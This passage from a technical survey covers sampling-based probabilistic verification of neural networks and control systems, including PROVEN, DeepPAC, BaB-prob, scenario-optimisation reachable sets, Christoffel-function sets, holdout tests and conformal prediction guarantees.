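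Raising δ to 0.05 also helps. The test with no failures allowed then needs only 299 samples, and the system in the table passes 74% of the time, but a borderline bad system also passes about one time in twenty.

If no failures are allowed, extra samples make the estimate more conservative, since a larger sample tends to have a lower minimum. Akella and colleagues drew 5,000 values from a standard normal distribution, for which the value-at-risk at ε = 0.01 is 2.33, and repeated this 30 times. Even the lowest of the 30 estimates was too high by 0.78. For a uniform distribution between −1 and 1, the same error was only 0.019, because its largest values cannot be far from the rest.

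Heavy-tailed distributions are the worst case. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues fed a small network with inputs from a Cauchy distribution, whose extreme values are so large that it has no mean, and looked for a disc containing the output with probability 0.999. The largest of 12,510 scores gave a radius of about 16,200. They also used the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits the error in an estimate of the whole distribution of scores. This gave a radius of about 770 but required 3.8 million samples, because the number needed grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error in the estimate.

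The comparison makes the second method look slightly better than it is. Its estimate may be off by 0.001, and the toolbox does not subtract this error, so the smaller disc's guarantee is actually 0.998. But most of the difference comes from using the single most extreme sample, and with 3.8 million samples the engineer could also have discarded thousands of them.

### Rare failures

When ε is small, the required number of samples is close to ln(1/δ)/ε. For δ = 0.00001, this is about 11,500 samples for a failure rate of one in a thousand and 11.5 million for one in a million. The taxiing simulator of Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues took two hours to complete 381 runs, or about 19 seconds per run. On the same machine, 11,500 runs would take two and a half days and 11.5 million would take almost seven years.

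Analyzing the same pass/fail data differently cannot reduce the number of samples required. With fewer samples, a system whose failure rate is just above ε would produce no failures with probability greater than δ, and the engineer could not distinguish it from a safe one. Using fewer samples requires additional information about the system or its inputs.

Rare-event sampling uses such information. One version, importance sampling, draws inputs from a distribution that causes failures more often, then weights each sample to correct for this. Another, multilevel splitting, uses a series of falling safety levels. It estimates how often the output falls below a fairly high level, then how often outputs below that level also fall below the next one, and so on until the level reaches zero. If the probability at each step is one in ten, six steps reach a probability of one in a million, using 6,000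 samples at a thousand per step. Webb and colleagues applied multilevel splitting to neural networks in 2019.

The savings depend on assumptions that the smallest-score test does not require. Importance sampling requires the probability density of the inputs, and a poor choice of the new distribution can make the estimate very unreliable. Splitting requires a safety level that falls gradually as failure approaches. If the system fails abruptly in a small isolated region, the intermediate levels lead the search elsewhere, and the estimate can be far too low with no sign that it is wrong. Anderson and Sojoudi note that Webb and colleagues give no theoretical guarantee for their estimate. They also note that their own theorem requires independent draws from the real input distribution, which rules out selective sampling.

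Another option is to reduce the computation each sample needs. Anderson and Sojoudi replace the deeper layers of a network with linear bounds, chosen so that the simplified network never has a higher safety level than the original. A certificate for the simplified network therefore also holds for the original. They tested this on random networks with 3 to 25 layers of 250 neurons, using 1,000 samples for each. Replacing most of the layers cut the sampling time by nearly two orders of magnitude in the deepest networks, and the certified level fell only slightly. However, the noise was limited to 0.1 on each of ten inputs, and linear bounds can become very loose with more noise.

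### Comparisons with PROVEN and DeepPAC

PROVEN, which Weng and colleagues introduced in 2019, relies entirely on such linear bounds. It bounds the classifier's margin above and below with linear functions of the input that hold throughout the noise region, then uses them to bound the probability of an error. It uses no samples, so its guarantee has no δ.

Anderson and Sojoudi compared it with the smallest sampled margin on four MNIST networks. They picked ten random pictures, chose one random rival digit for each, and added uniform noise up to a given radius to every pixel. With δ = 0.00001, they used 25,026 samples for ε = 0.001, 251 for ε = 0.1 and 101 for ε = 0.25. The table gives the average lower bounds on the probabilistic level for the smallest and the largest network at ε = 0.001.

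| Noise radius | Two layers of 20: PROVEN | Two layers of 20: smallest score | Three layers of 1,024: PROVEN | Three layers of 1,024: smallest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 24.51 | 14.11 | 68.87 | 36.86 |
| 0.05 | −1.33 | 12.34 | −111.09 | 34.32 |
| 0.1 | −42.09 | 10.25 | −729.24 | 31.10 |
| 0.5 | −404.42 | −7.21 | −6,872.3 | 6.89 |

At the larger radii, the sampled bound is far better, especially for the larger network. PROVEN's linear functions must hold for every input in the noise region, and the gap between these functions grows with each layer and with the size of the region. The same pattern appeared on a network for CIFAR-10 (a dataset of small colour photographs) with five layers of 2,048 neurons. When the radius rose from 0.001 to 0.01, PROVEN's bound fell from 48.80 to −8,717, while the sampled bound fell from 33.26 to 32.62. On linear classifiers, where linear bounds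 add no error, the two methods nearly agreed at small radii and either both succeeded or both failed.

Anderson and Sojoudi conclude that PROVEN is tighter at small radii, but their figures for those radii look odd. For the largest network at radius 0.01, the smallest of 101 sampled margins averaged 37.12 and the smallest of 25,026 averaged 36.86, so the margins must have been tightly bunched. Yet PROVEN's lower bound on the margin that three-quarters of outputs reach averaged 69.41. These results can hardly both be correct for the same pictures and rival classes. Perhaps the random choices of pictures and classes differed between the two methods. That would not explain the gap of several hundred at large radii, so the result there stands.

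At radius 0.5, only 80% of the largest network's pictures received a certificate, even though its average bound was positive. Each certificate also covers only one randomly chosen rival digit, so it does not limit the overall chance of a wrong answer. Using the smallest of all nine margins as the score would have limited that chance with the same number of samples.

DeepPAC, a sampling method from 2021, also uses a linear function. It fits a linear bound on the margin to the samples, then finds the bound's lowest value over the noise region. The number of parameters grows with the number of inputs times the number of rival classes. For an MNIST picture with 784 pixels and nine rivals, the sample-size formula gives 141,551 samples at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001. The equivalent formula for the smallest score gives 251.

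Anderson and Sojoudi therefore compared the smallest-score method with DeepPAC on a small random classifier with two inputs and two outputs, using ten starting inputs and noise radii from 0.1 to 1. The two methods gave similar bounds at small radii. At a radius of 0.4, the smallest score still certified the network on average, but DeepPAC did not because a linear function no longer fitted the margin well. DeepPAC needs more samples, but it also shows roughly how the margin changes with the input, which a single minimum cannot show.

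### Probabilistic verification in 2025 and 2026

*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) improves on PROVEN, previously the best analytical method, by dividing the problem into cases. In the networks it studies, each neuron outputs zero if its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on unchanged. Each case fixes whether a particular neuron's input is negative, which makes that neuron exactly linear and tightens the bounds. The method bounds the probability of a safe output in each case, adds up the bounds, and keeps splitting until the total is tight enough to decide whether the output is safe with the required probability.

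Each method had 120 seconds to decide whether a classifier with Gaussian input noise keeps its answer with probability at least 0.95. On an MNIST network with six hidden layers of 256 neurons, PROVEN settled 23% of the problems and BaB-prob settled all of them. On the hardest CIFAR-10 network, which has four convolutional layers, the better version of BaB-prob settled 33% and PROVEN settled 3%. On ACAS Xu, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with only five inputs, an older approach that divides the input space instead of the neurons settled 92% of the problems, compared with 48% for BaB-prob.

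Li and colleagues also divide the input space, but they use samples to look for the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs and divide the space into boxes along it. They then prove that individual boxes are entirely safe or entirely unsafe. Adding up the probabilities of these boxes gives a guaranteed range for the probability of a safe output. For one ACAS Xu network, their method took 47 seconds to find a range of 0.985 to 1, while an earlier method, ProbStar, took 316 seconds to find a range of 0.934 to 0.997. For the other eight networks, their method's lower bound was between 0.913 and 0.973. The ranges were much wider for a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, and in one case the method could not classify inputs with a total probability of 0.65. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the number of boxes can still become unmanageable as inputs are added.

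Sampling can handle large networks. In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) certified image classifiers with up to 9.5 million parameters. They sample pictures and score each one by how much an adversary would have to change it to alter the network's answer. They then take the smallest score among the pictures that the network classifies with at least a given confidence, and use it as a lower bound for new pictures that meet the same confidence threshold.

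Blohm and colleagues used 989,534 pictures for ε = 0.0001 so that the guarantee would hold for all confidence thresholds at once. A single fixed threshold would have needed about 53,000. The bounds were consistent with separate test pictures in 211 of 230 experiments. For the largest networks, however, they found the scores with an attack algorithm, which can miss a smaller harmful change, so the certificate's reliability depends on the attack's.

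Other researchers use sampled minima as a step in a larger procedure. To find the safe parts of a network's input space, Marzari and colleagues sample a region and call it safe if the smallest score is zero or more and unsafe if the largest score is negative. Otherwise, they split it in two and repeat the test on each half. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) reports that this splitting can produce so many regions that the computer runs out of memory, and proposes a method based on random forests instead. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) applies the scenario approach to neural networks that serve as safety certificates for controllers. It optimises only the last layer on sampled states, which keeps the program convex and scales better than training with guaranteed bounds.

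Wang and Tsiotras did not include a sampling method in their comparison, so it is hard to say how much the new analytical methods gain over plain sampling. When the input has many dimensions, they also use random sampling to estimate the probability of each case, and they report a confidence above 0.9999 for nearly all problems. At that confidence and a required probability of 0.95, the smallest-score test needs 180 runs of the network, which take a fraction of a second. It would probably certify most of the clearly safe networks in their benchmark. The analytical methods are more useful when the failure rate is close to the limit, when the engineer wants proof that a network is unsafe, or when the input has few enough dimensions to calculate the probabilities exactly.

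## Estimating the output set by fitting a shape to samples

A certificate based on the smallest score gives almost no information about where the outputs fall. An engineer who has to keep other vehicles clear of a taxiing aircraft needs a region, preferably small, that the aircraft will probably stay inside. The usual approach is to choose a family of shapes, such as balls or ellipsoids, draw N outputs, and find the smallest member of the family that contains them all. With confidence 1 − δ, this set should be an ε-cover, meaning that it contains a new output with probability at least 1 − ε.

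Fitting the shape is another scenario program. The parameters θ describe the shape, the program minimizes its size, and each sampled output adds the constraint that the shape must contain it. The same samples determine the set and support the guarantee. Dietrich and colleagues point out in their 2026 comparison that neither conformal prediction nor a holdout test allows this.

### Tolerance regions and minimum-volume sets

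Statisticians solved the one-dimensional version in the 1940s. Wilks took the interval from the smallest to the largest of N sampled values. His equation gives the sample size at which this interval contains a chosen share of any continuous population with a chosen probability, and *Wilks tolerance limit sample sizes* explains how to solve it. The N values divide the line into N + 1 blocks, and the joint distribution of the blocks' probabilities is the same for every continuous population. Wilks's interval leaves out the two end blocks. *Non-Parametric Tolerance Limits* (Murphy, 1948) provides graphs for regions that leave out any number m of blocks, with examples in one and two variables. Murphy's equation uses the incomplete beta function, but it is equivalent to setting the binomial sum of Campi and Garatti equal to δ, with m in place of p. An interval has two parameters, its endpoints,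 and leaves out two blocks, so both equations give the same sample size, which is 1,418 for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.00001.

Murphy's equation depends only on how many blocks the region leaves out, so it gives no reason to prefer a small region to a large one. In *Learning Minimum Volume Sets*, Scott and Nowak (2006) look for the smallest-volume set that has at least a given probability, using only independent samples from the distribution. If the distribution has a density, this set generally consists of the points where the density exceeds some threshold. Scott and Nowak mention anomaly detection as one use, since a point outside the set is unusual. The methods below also look for a small set, but they restrict the search to a family of sets that a computer can handle and attach a guarantee like Murphy's.

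### Fitting an ellipsoid

Devonport and Arcak (2020), in *Estimating Reachable Sets with Scenario Optimization*, estimate where a moving system will be at a fixed time. They first draw N random combinations of initial state, control input and disturbance, simulate each one, and record the final states z₁, …, z_N, each a list of n numbers.

They then describe a candidate set as all points z for which ‖Az − b‖ ≤ 1, where A is a symmetric n × n matrix with positive eigenvalues and b is a list of n numbers. The map from z to Az − b turns the set into a ball of radius 1 around the origin, so the set's centre is A⁻¹b. If ‖·‖ is ordinary length, the set is an ellipsoid. If ‖·‖ is the largest absolute value of the coordinates and A is diagonal, the set is a box with sides parallel to the axes. The unknowns A and b enter the condition linearly, so every constraint is convex. The more natural form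 ‖A(z − c)‖ ≤ 1, where c is the centre, would make the problem non-convex because it multiplies the unknowns A and c.

The volume of the set is the volume of the unit ball divided by the determinant of A. Its logarithm is therefore a constant minus log det A, and the program is

minimise −log det A subject to ‖Azᵢ − b‖ ≤ 1 for i = 1, …, N.

This objective is convex in A, so standard software can find the smallest set. (If all the final states lie in a plane or some other flat subspace, the volume can shrink towards zero and there is no smallest set. The engineer then has to drop a redundant coordinate first.)

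The last step is to count the parameters and read off the guarantee. Devonport and Arcak use the sample size

N ≥ (1/ε)(e/(e − 1))(ln(1/δ) + p).

The factor e/(e − 1) is about 1.58, so this formula requires about a fifth fewer samples than the simple one in the previous sections, where the factor is 2.

They tested the method on a powered leg brace that helps its user stand up from a chair in 3.5 seconds. The model has six states and twelve parameters that depend on the user's weight, which could vary by 5%. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 10⁻⁹, the formula requires 1,510 simulations for a general ellipsoid and 1,036 for one with axes parallel to the coordinate axes. They fitted sets at the start, middle and end of the movement, then tested them on 46,052 new simulations. The general ellipsoids contained 99.3% to 99.7% of these, and the axis-aligned ones 99.6% to 99.8%. For the general ellipsoids, the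 simulations used for fitting took 76 minutes and the optimisation took 24 seconds.

The sets therefore missed well under 1% of the runs, although the guarantee allows 5%. Part of this gap comes from choosing a very small δ. Calafiore and Campi's result implies that a set fitted by a convex program with 27 parameters and 1,510 samples misses, on average, at most 27/1,511, or 1.8%, of runs. The rest of the 5% allows for a very unlucky sample.

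The 95% applies to parameters drawn as Devonport and Arcak drew them, uniformly from the permitted range. Some random quantities, such as wind or sensor noise, have a natural distribution. For others, the engineer has to choose a distribution just to draw samples. The guarantee then applies only to runs drawn from that distribution, so it does not give the share of real patients whom the brace will help stand up safely.

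### The cost of each shape

A ball in n dimensions has n + 1 parameters, n for the centre and one for the radius. An ellipsoid has n(n + 3)/2, because its symmetric n × n matrix has n(n + 1)/2 independent entries and b adds n more. Requiring the matrix to be diagonal reduces the total to 2n. The table shows how these counts affect the number of samples required for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.00001. The third column uses the simple formula, with the factor 2, and the last column gives approximate solutions of the exact binomial sum.

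| Set | Parameters, p | Samples, simple formula | Samples, binomial sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score per output, any dimension | 1 | 2,503 | 1,146 |
| Ball, 10 dimensions | 11 | 4,503 | about 3,100 |
| Axis-aligned ellipsoid or box, 10 dimensions | 20 | 6,303 | about 4,500 |
| Ellipsoid, 10 dimensions | 65 | 15,303 | about 10,500 |
| Ball, 100 dimensions | 101 | 22,503 | about 15,000 |
| Axis-aligned ellipsoid or box, 100 dimensions | 200 | 42,303 | about 26,600 |
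| Ellipsoid, 100 dimensions | 5,150 | 1,032,303 | about 546,000 |

Most simulators are fast enough to fit an ellipsoid in 10 dimensions but not in 100, at least when the simple formula sets the number of samples. At 19 seconds per run, the speed of the taxiing simulator in the previous section, sampling in 100 dimensions would take five days for the ball and 227 days for the ellipsoid. Using the binomial sum instead would only halve the ellipsoid's time.

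The extra parameters can be worth the additional samples because they allow a much tighter fit. Anderson and Sojoudi illustrate this with a line segment, which a thin ellipse can fit much more closely than a disc can. Suppose that two outputs rise and fall together, so that the samples fill a strip 2 units long and 0.1 wide at 45 degrees to the axes. The smallest disc around the strip has an area of about 3.1, and the smallest ellipse about 0.3. By symmetry, the smallest axis-aligned ellipse is the disc itself, and the smallest axis-aligned box has an area of about 2.2. So although diagonal matrices save samples, they lose most of their advantage when the outputs are strongly correlated.

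An engineer can also reduce the number of parameters, and therefore the number of samples required, by leaving out outputs that do not matter. The parameter count depends only on the dimension of the space in which the engineer fits the set, not on how many random inputs the system has or how many internal states the set ignores. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with Christoffel Functions* (Devonport, Yang and colleagues, 2021) tested this on a six-state model of a drone in which only horizontal position and altitude mattered. It estimated a set for all six states and projected it onto those two, then estimated a set for the two directly. The results were similar, though the direct estimate was slightly tighter. By the paper's sample formula, which the next part explains, the six-dimensional set requires about two million samples and the two-dimensional set requires 32,292.

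### Level sets of Christoffel functions

Balls, boxes and ellipsoids are all convex, so none of them can follow an output set that is bent, has a hole or consists of separate pieces. Devonport and colleagues handle such sets with a polynomial computed from the samples. Let v(y) be the list of all products of the coordinates of y up to degree d, including the constant 1. In two dimensions and for d = 2, the list is 1, y₁, y₂, y₁², y₁y₂, y₂². From the samples they compute

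M = (1/N) Σ v(yᵢ)v(yᵢ)ᵀ and q(y) = v(y)ᵀM⁻¹v(y).

The function q is the empirical inverse Christoffel function, which measures how far a point lies from the bulk of the samples. Among all polynomials of degree at most d that equal 1 at the point y, the smallest possible mean square over the samples is 1/q(y). If y is far from the samples, some polynomial can equal 1 there and stay close to zero at every sample, so q(y) is large. If y is surrounded by samples, a polynomial that equals 1 at y usually cannot fall quickly enough to be small at the nearby samples, so q(y) is moderate. The average of q over the samples always equals the length of the list v, which is 66 in two dimensions with d = 10.

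With d = 1, q(y) is 1 plus the squared distance from the sample mean, with distance scaled by the spread of the data in each direction. The points where q is below a given level then form an ellipsoid. Higher degrees allow more complex curved boundaries and holes.

The level is easy to choose. Devonport and colleagues take α, the largest value of q at any sample, and the estimated set contains all points y for which q(y) ≤ α. This looks like the one-score method from the previous section with q as the score, but the one-parameter guarantee does not apply, because q itself depends on the same samples. They rely instead on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which is the largest number of points that a family of sets can separate in every possible way. For sets defined by a polynomial of degree 2d in n variables it is C(n + 2d, n), the number of coefficients of such a polynomial. The resulting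 condition is

N ≥ (5/ε)(ln(4/δ) + C(n + 2d, n) ln(40/ε)).

Their main example is the Duffing oscillator, the chaotic system that Dietrich and colleagues later used when they counted occupied cells. With d = 10 there are 231 coefficients, and for ε = 0.05 and δ = 10⁻⁹ the formula requires 156,626 simulations. The computation took 39 minutes on a laptop and 41 seconds on a machine with 96 processor cores. The estimated set closely followed the cloud of final states and left out an empty region inside it. In a check with 46,052 fresh runs, the set missed one, a rate of 0.002%.

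The contrast between 0.002% and the permitted 5% suggests that the formula requires far more samples than necessary. A comparison with ellipsoids also suggests this. With d = 1, the estimated set is an ellipsoid. In 10 dimensions, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.00001, the formula requires about 280,000 samples, while the convex program for the smallest ellipsoid requires 15,303. A large part of the sample requirement therefore comes from the method of proof, which has to cover every set in the family, even those the algorithm could never return. The rest comes from the richness of the family and grows very quickly. With d = 2, the formula requires about 4.2 million samples in 10 dimensions and 19 billion in 100.

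In a longer version of the work, *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis and Support Set Estimation with Christoffel Functions*, Devonport, Yang and colleagues (2021) replace the argument based on dimension with a PAC-Bayes bound, which depends on how far the data move the estimator from a starting distribution chosen in advance. They report that the new bound gives the same guarantee with far fewer samples. It also covers versions of q that replace the list of products with a kernel, a general similarity function between points. In this form, q(y) equals the remaining uncertainty at y of a Gaussian process (a standard method for estimating a function from measurements) fitted to measurements at all the samples. This uncertainty is small near the samples and grows away from them, so q can still serve as a score.

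*Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (2025) keeps the polynomial but builds the set from a small part of the data. The algorithm fits a Christoffel set to a few samples, adds the sample that falls furthest outside it, and fits again. It stops when the set contains every unused sample. The guarantee then depends on how many samples the algorithm picked, much as the general scenario bound depends on the size of the smallest group of samples that reproduces the answer. The number of coefficients therefore doesn't affect the guarantee if a few dozen well-chosen samples determine the set.

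In *DaDRA*, Mejia, Devonport and Arcak (2021) combined the norm-ball and Christoffel estimators in a Python library and used it to tune the controller of a drone with twelve states. The drone had to fly a clover-leaf path in wind without entering a forbidden cylinder. They adjusted the controller in a simulation without wind until the estimated set followed the path and avoided the cylinder, then added the wind. An engineer who works this way should draw fresh samples after every adjustment, and the failure probabilities of all the attempts add up. With δ = 10⁻⁹, the value in the library's oscillator example, a thousand attempts would bring the total to only one in a million.

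### Cells and radial basis functions

Another way to obtain a non-convex set is to assemble it from simple pieces, such as the occupied grid cells that Dietrich and colleagues use. For the Duffing oscillator, they bound the miss probability at 7.8%, which is a weaker guarantee than the Christoffel method's 5%, but they needed only about one thirtieth as many simulations.

Grids work poorly in higher dimensions. Keeping 20 cells along each axis takes 400 cells in two dimensions and 64 million in six. Dietrich and colleagues also tried the method on a drone with six states, and divided each axis, from −100 to 100, into only ten parts. A thousand samples then occupied 19 cells, and the bound was 11%. But each cell was 20 metres wide in position and in altitude, so the estimate did little to locate the drone. With smaller cells, the samples would occupy more of them and the bound would be weaker.

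Their second method uses radial basis functions, which are smooth bumps with a centre and a width. The estimated set contains the points where the bumps add up to at least a fixed threshold. The program makes the widths as small as possible while keeping every sample inside. Overlapping bumps merge into curved shapes, and distant ones produce separate pieces. With two bumps and 1,000 samples of the oscillator, 19 samples determined the widths, and the bound was about 12%, compared with 25% for the grid.

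The calculation took seven minutes instead of 1.7 seconds, because the algorithm has to leave out each sample in turn and check whether the widths change. In 100 repetitions, the number of influential samples varied from 5 to 24. This variation affects the bound, which was 3.3% with 2,000 samples but 3.5% with 3,000.

The bound for the bumps has a problem, at least as Dietrich and colleagues write the algorithm. The algorithm places the centres by clustering all the samples and doesn't move them when it leaves a sample out. The theorem requires the counted samples to reproduce the whole answer, including the centres, but 19 samples on their own would generally produce different clusters. An engineer could avoid this by using a separate batch of data to place the centres.

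The choice of shape family is therefore a tradeoff between a tight fit and a small number of samples. A ball needs few samples but may be mostly empty. A curved set can fit closely, but it needs more samples or a weaker guarantee. Neither kind of guarantee limits how far outside the set a missed output can lie, which a later section on geometric accuracy discusses.

### Trading size against coverage of whole trajectories

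Another limitation of the sets for the leg brace is that each one's guarantee applies only to the state at a single time. If each of three sets misses up to 5% of the runs, as many as 15% could leave at least one of them. With 26 time steps, the same sum gives 130%, so it guarantees nothing. To limit the share of runs that leave a set at any step, an engineer has to treat each whole trajectory as one sample and count it as missed if it leaves even one set.

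A single unusual trajectory can then enlarge the sets at many steps. The discarding theorem offers one remedy, but the engineer has to fix the number of discarded trajectories beforehand and then search for the ones whose removal helps most. Pantazis and Chong (2026), in *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*, let the optimisation decide. They give each trajectory a slack variable ξᵢ ≥ 0, the amount by which it may overshoot the sets, and charge for it. For balls with centre c_t and radius r_t at time t, the program is essentially

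minimise Σ r_t + ρ Σ ξᵢ subject to ‖yᵢ(t) − c_t‖ ≤ r_t + ξᵢ for every trajectory i and time t.

The penalty ρ controls the trade-off between size and coverage. Suppose the shape is a single ball. Enlarging its radius by a small amount h adds h to the objective, but it also reduces the slack of every sample outside the ball by h, which subtracts ρh from the objective for each of them. If more than 1/ρ samples were outside, a larger ball would have a lower objective. The best ball therefore leaves out at most 1/ρ samples, which is ten for ρ = 0.1. With a very large ρ it leaves out none, and the program becomes that of Devonport and Arcak.

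Pantazis and Chong compute the guarantee after fitting the sets. They count the trajectories that leave the sets or touch their boundary, then use an equation similar to the wait-and-judge one to convert this count into lower and upper limits on the probability that a new trajectory leaves the sets. A smaller ρ gives smaller sets, but more trajectories fall outside them, so the upper limit generally rises.

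They tested balls, ellipsoids and zonotopes on a system with two states and 25 time steps after the initial state, using up to 1,000 trajectories. (A zonotope is a many-sided shape made up of all the points reachable from its centre by moving limited distances along a few fixed directions.) The sets grew with ρ, and the measured miss rate stayed below the theoretical limit in every case. The zonotopes were the tightest but needed more trajectories for the same guarantee. The program can also allow for small errors in the recorded trajectories, which gives some protection when the distribution changes.

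A second program by the same authors deals with states that nobody can measure directly. Pantazis and Chong (2026), in *Set-based State Estimation for Unknown Dynamical Systems from Noisy Output Data*, assume that the engineer records only the control inputs and noisy sensor readings. They fit a box around the readings at each time step, with a centre and side lengths that depend on the earlier inputs. They then work backwards to all the states that could have produced a reading in the box, given the limits on the sensor noise. If the readings are a known linear function of the state, the largest distance between two states in this set is at most

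2 Σ ωⱼaⱼ + b,

where aⱼ is half the width of the box for reading j, ωⱼ measures how strongly an error in that reading affects the estimated state, and b is the contribution of the noise. The first term is linear in the parameters, so Pantazis and Chong minimise it together with the slack in a linear program, which is among the easiest kinds of optimisation problem to solve.

The example has two states and 16 time steps. The sensor multiplies the second state by 0.14, so an error in its reading counts 1/0.14, or about seven, times as much as an error in the first. The argument about enlarging a ball also applies here. Widening every box by h on each side adds 16 × 2 × (1 + 1/0.14)h, or about 261h, to the objective and subtracts ρh for each trajectory outside. For ρ = 5, the program therefore leaves out at most 52 trajectories, however many the engineer supplies. That is about 10% of 500 trajectories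 but under 3% of 2,000. This limit helps explain why the measured miss rate in the simulations fell as the number of trajectories grew while ρ stayed the same. To leave out a fixed share of the data, an engineer has to lower ρ in inverse proportion to the number of trajectories.

With confidence 1 − δ, the guarantee bounds the probability that a new run either leaves its sets at some step or produces a set larger than the fitted size limit. A set can exceed the size limit because the boxes depend on the inputs, and a new run may have more extreme inputs than any in the sample. If the engineer knows the distribution of the sensor noise but not a strict limit on it, they can simulate noise values and use the largest as the limit. The one-parameter formula bounds the probability of exceeding this noise limit, and that bound is added to the bound for the two events above.

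The method also requires sensors that can distinguish any two states. If they measure only position, every speed is consistent with every reading, so the estimated set is unbounded in speed. A model of the motion would relate speed to successive positions, but the method doesn't use one, so more data cannot bound the speed.

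## Checking and adjusting a fitted set

The guarantees for fitted shapes depend on how many parameters the set had, which samples determined it, or how rich a family of shapes it came from. An engineer who has fresh outputs, not used to build the set, can check or adjust it without this information. A holdout test leaves the set unchanged and uses the fresh outputs to bound how often outputs fall outside it. Conformal prediction uses them to move the set's boundary until outputs fall outside it at a chosen rate. Both methods work for an ellipsoid, a region produced by a neural network, or one sketched by hand.

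### Counting misses on fresh samples

Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method*, recommend the holdout test for reachable sets. The engineer finishes the set, draws M fresh outputs and counts the number k that fall outside. If the set's violation probability were ε, the probability of at most k misses would be

Σ C(M, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(M − i), summed over i = 0, 1, …, k.

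This binomial tail shrinks as ε grows. The engineer finds the ε at which it equals δ and reports that value as an upper bound on the violation probability. This bound is the upper end of the Clopper–Pearson interval, which dates from 1934.

If there are no misses, the sum is (1 − ε)^M, so the engineer needs the same number of fresh outputs as for the smallest-score test. The bound is then at most ln(1/δ)/M.

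The count k is random, so the reported bound can be too low. This happens only if k is unusually small for the set's true violation probability, and ε is chosen so that the probability of such a small count is at most δ.

Fresh samples are easy to get from a fast simulator, but with a fixed budget the engineer must split the samples between fitting and testing. Dietrich and colleagues tried several splits of 3,000 simulations of the Duffing oscillator, with δ = 10⁻⁹ and sets made from two radial basis functions. They measured the size of each set by the combined width of the two bumps.

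| Samples for fitting | Samples for testing | Size of the set | Bound on the violation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,990 | 0.57 | 77.6% |
| 100 | 2,900 | 1.44 | 8.9% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 1.64 | 2.4% |
| 1,500 | 1,500 | 1.54 | 1.8% |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 1.56 | 2.4% |
| 2,900 | 100 | 1.55 | 21.4% |
| 2,990 | 10 | 1.53 | 87.4% |

The bounds at the top of the table are poor because ten samples give a bad set. At the bottom, the set is good, but ten tests are too few to prove it because the bound is 87.4% even with no misses.

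The wait-and-judge approach fitted a set of almost the same size to all 3,000 samples and gave a bound of 3.5%. It took about 22 minutes, while each holdout run took 10 to 15 seconds. For a drone with six states, the best division gave a bound of 1.9% in under a minute, and wait-and-judge gave 5.1% in five and a half hours. The holdout bound also holds however the algorithm placed the cluster centres, so the doubt raised about them in the previous section doesn't apply.

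Splitting the data sometimes gives a weaker bound than fitting on all of it. An ellipse in two dimensions has only five parameters, so the binomial theorem for convex programs bounds its violation probability at about 1.0% when all 3,000 samples go into the fit. A holdout test with 1,500 samples gives a bound of at least 1.4% at the same δ, even with no misses. The holdout test is most useful when the set has many parameters or comes from a non-convex problem.

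### Moving the boundary to a chosen rank

If a holdout test shows that a set misses too many outputs, the engineer has to build another. Conformal prediction instead adjusts the existing set, using a score that grows as an output moves outwards. For an ellipsoid ‖Az − b‖ ≤ 1, the natural score is ‖Az − b‖. Replacing the threshold 1 with another number q resizes the ellipsoid without moving its centre or changing its proportions.

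In split conformal prediction, the usual version, the engineer first fits the shape and then draws K fresh outputs, called the calibration sample. The engineer sorts the outputs' scores and sets q to the (K − k)th smallest, so that k calibration outputs lie outside the adjusted set.

The basic guarantee follows from ranking. If the outputs are independent draws from the same distribution and no scores are tied, the score of a new output is equally likely to take any of the K + 1 places among the calibration scores. It exceeds q if it lands in one of the top k + 1 places, so the new output falls outside with probability

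(k + 1)/(K + 1).

For a target of 5% and 100 calibration outputs, the usual rule is k = 4, which gives 5/101, or 4.95%.

This probability is an average over all the calibration samples the engineer might have drawn. The engineer has only one sample, and the set it produces may be worse than average. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calculates that in this example the adjusted set has a 43.6% probability of containing less than 95% of outputs. The table shows how the choice of k affects both guarantees for 100 calibration outputs.

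| Outputs left outside, k | Average violation probability | Chance that the set misses more than 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 1.98% | 3.7% |
| 2 | 2.97% | 11.8% |
| 3 | 3.96% | 25.8% |
| 4 | 4.95% | 43.6% |

An engineer who wants 95% coverage with 95% confidence can therefore leave out only one output. Huang and colleagues use this rule, choosing the largest k for which the chance in the last column is at most δ. At ε = δ = 0.05 they need at least 59 calibration outputs, because with fewer the chance exceeds δ even at k = 0. The rule comes from *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012), which also gives a simpler formula based on Hoeffding's inequality. The simpler formula is no use in this example because its allowance for uncertainty, about 12 percentage points, would lower the 5% target to below zero.

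With more calibration data, the two guarantees move closer together. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) that 1,000 calibration points are enough for most purposes. With that many points and a 5% target, the violation probability usually lies between about 3.7% and 6.4%. That may be close enough for a weather forecast, but someone certifying an aircraft will want the guarantee that holds with confidence 1 − δ. Measuring the coverage afterwards doesn't determine it exactly, because a finite test sample adds its own random error, as *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) points out.

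### The same binomial tail

The last column of the table comes from the same binomial sum as the holdout test. Let c be the score that a new output exceeds with probability exactly ε. The adjusted set misses more than ε if its threshold q is below c. Since q is the (K − k)th smallest score, this happens exactly when at most k of the K calibration scores lie above c. Each score does so independently with probability ε, so

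P(V > ε) = Σ C(K, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(K − i), summed over i = 0, 1, …, k.

One-parameter scenario optimisation also leads to this sum. If the engineer discards the k largest scores, the smallest threshold that covers the rest is again the (K − k)th smallest score, and Campi and Garatti's discarding theorem gives the same tail. O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025) work out this correspondence in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* and show that the bound is exact when the scores have no ties.

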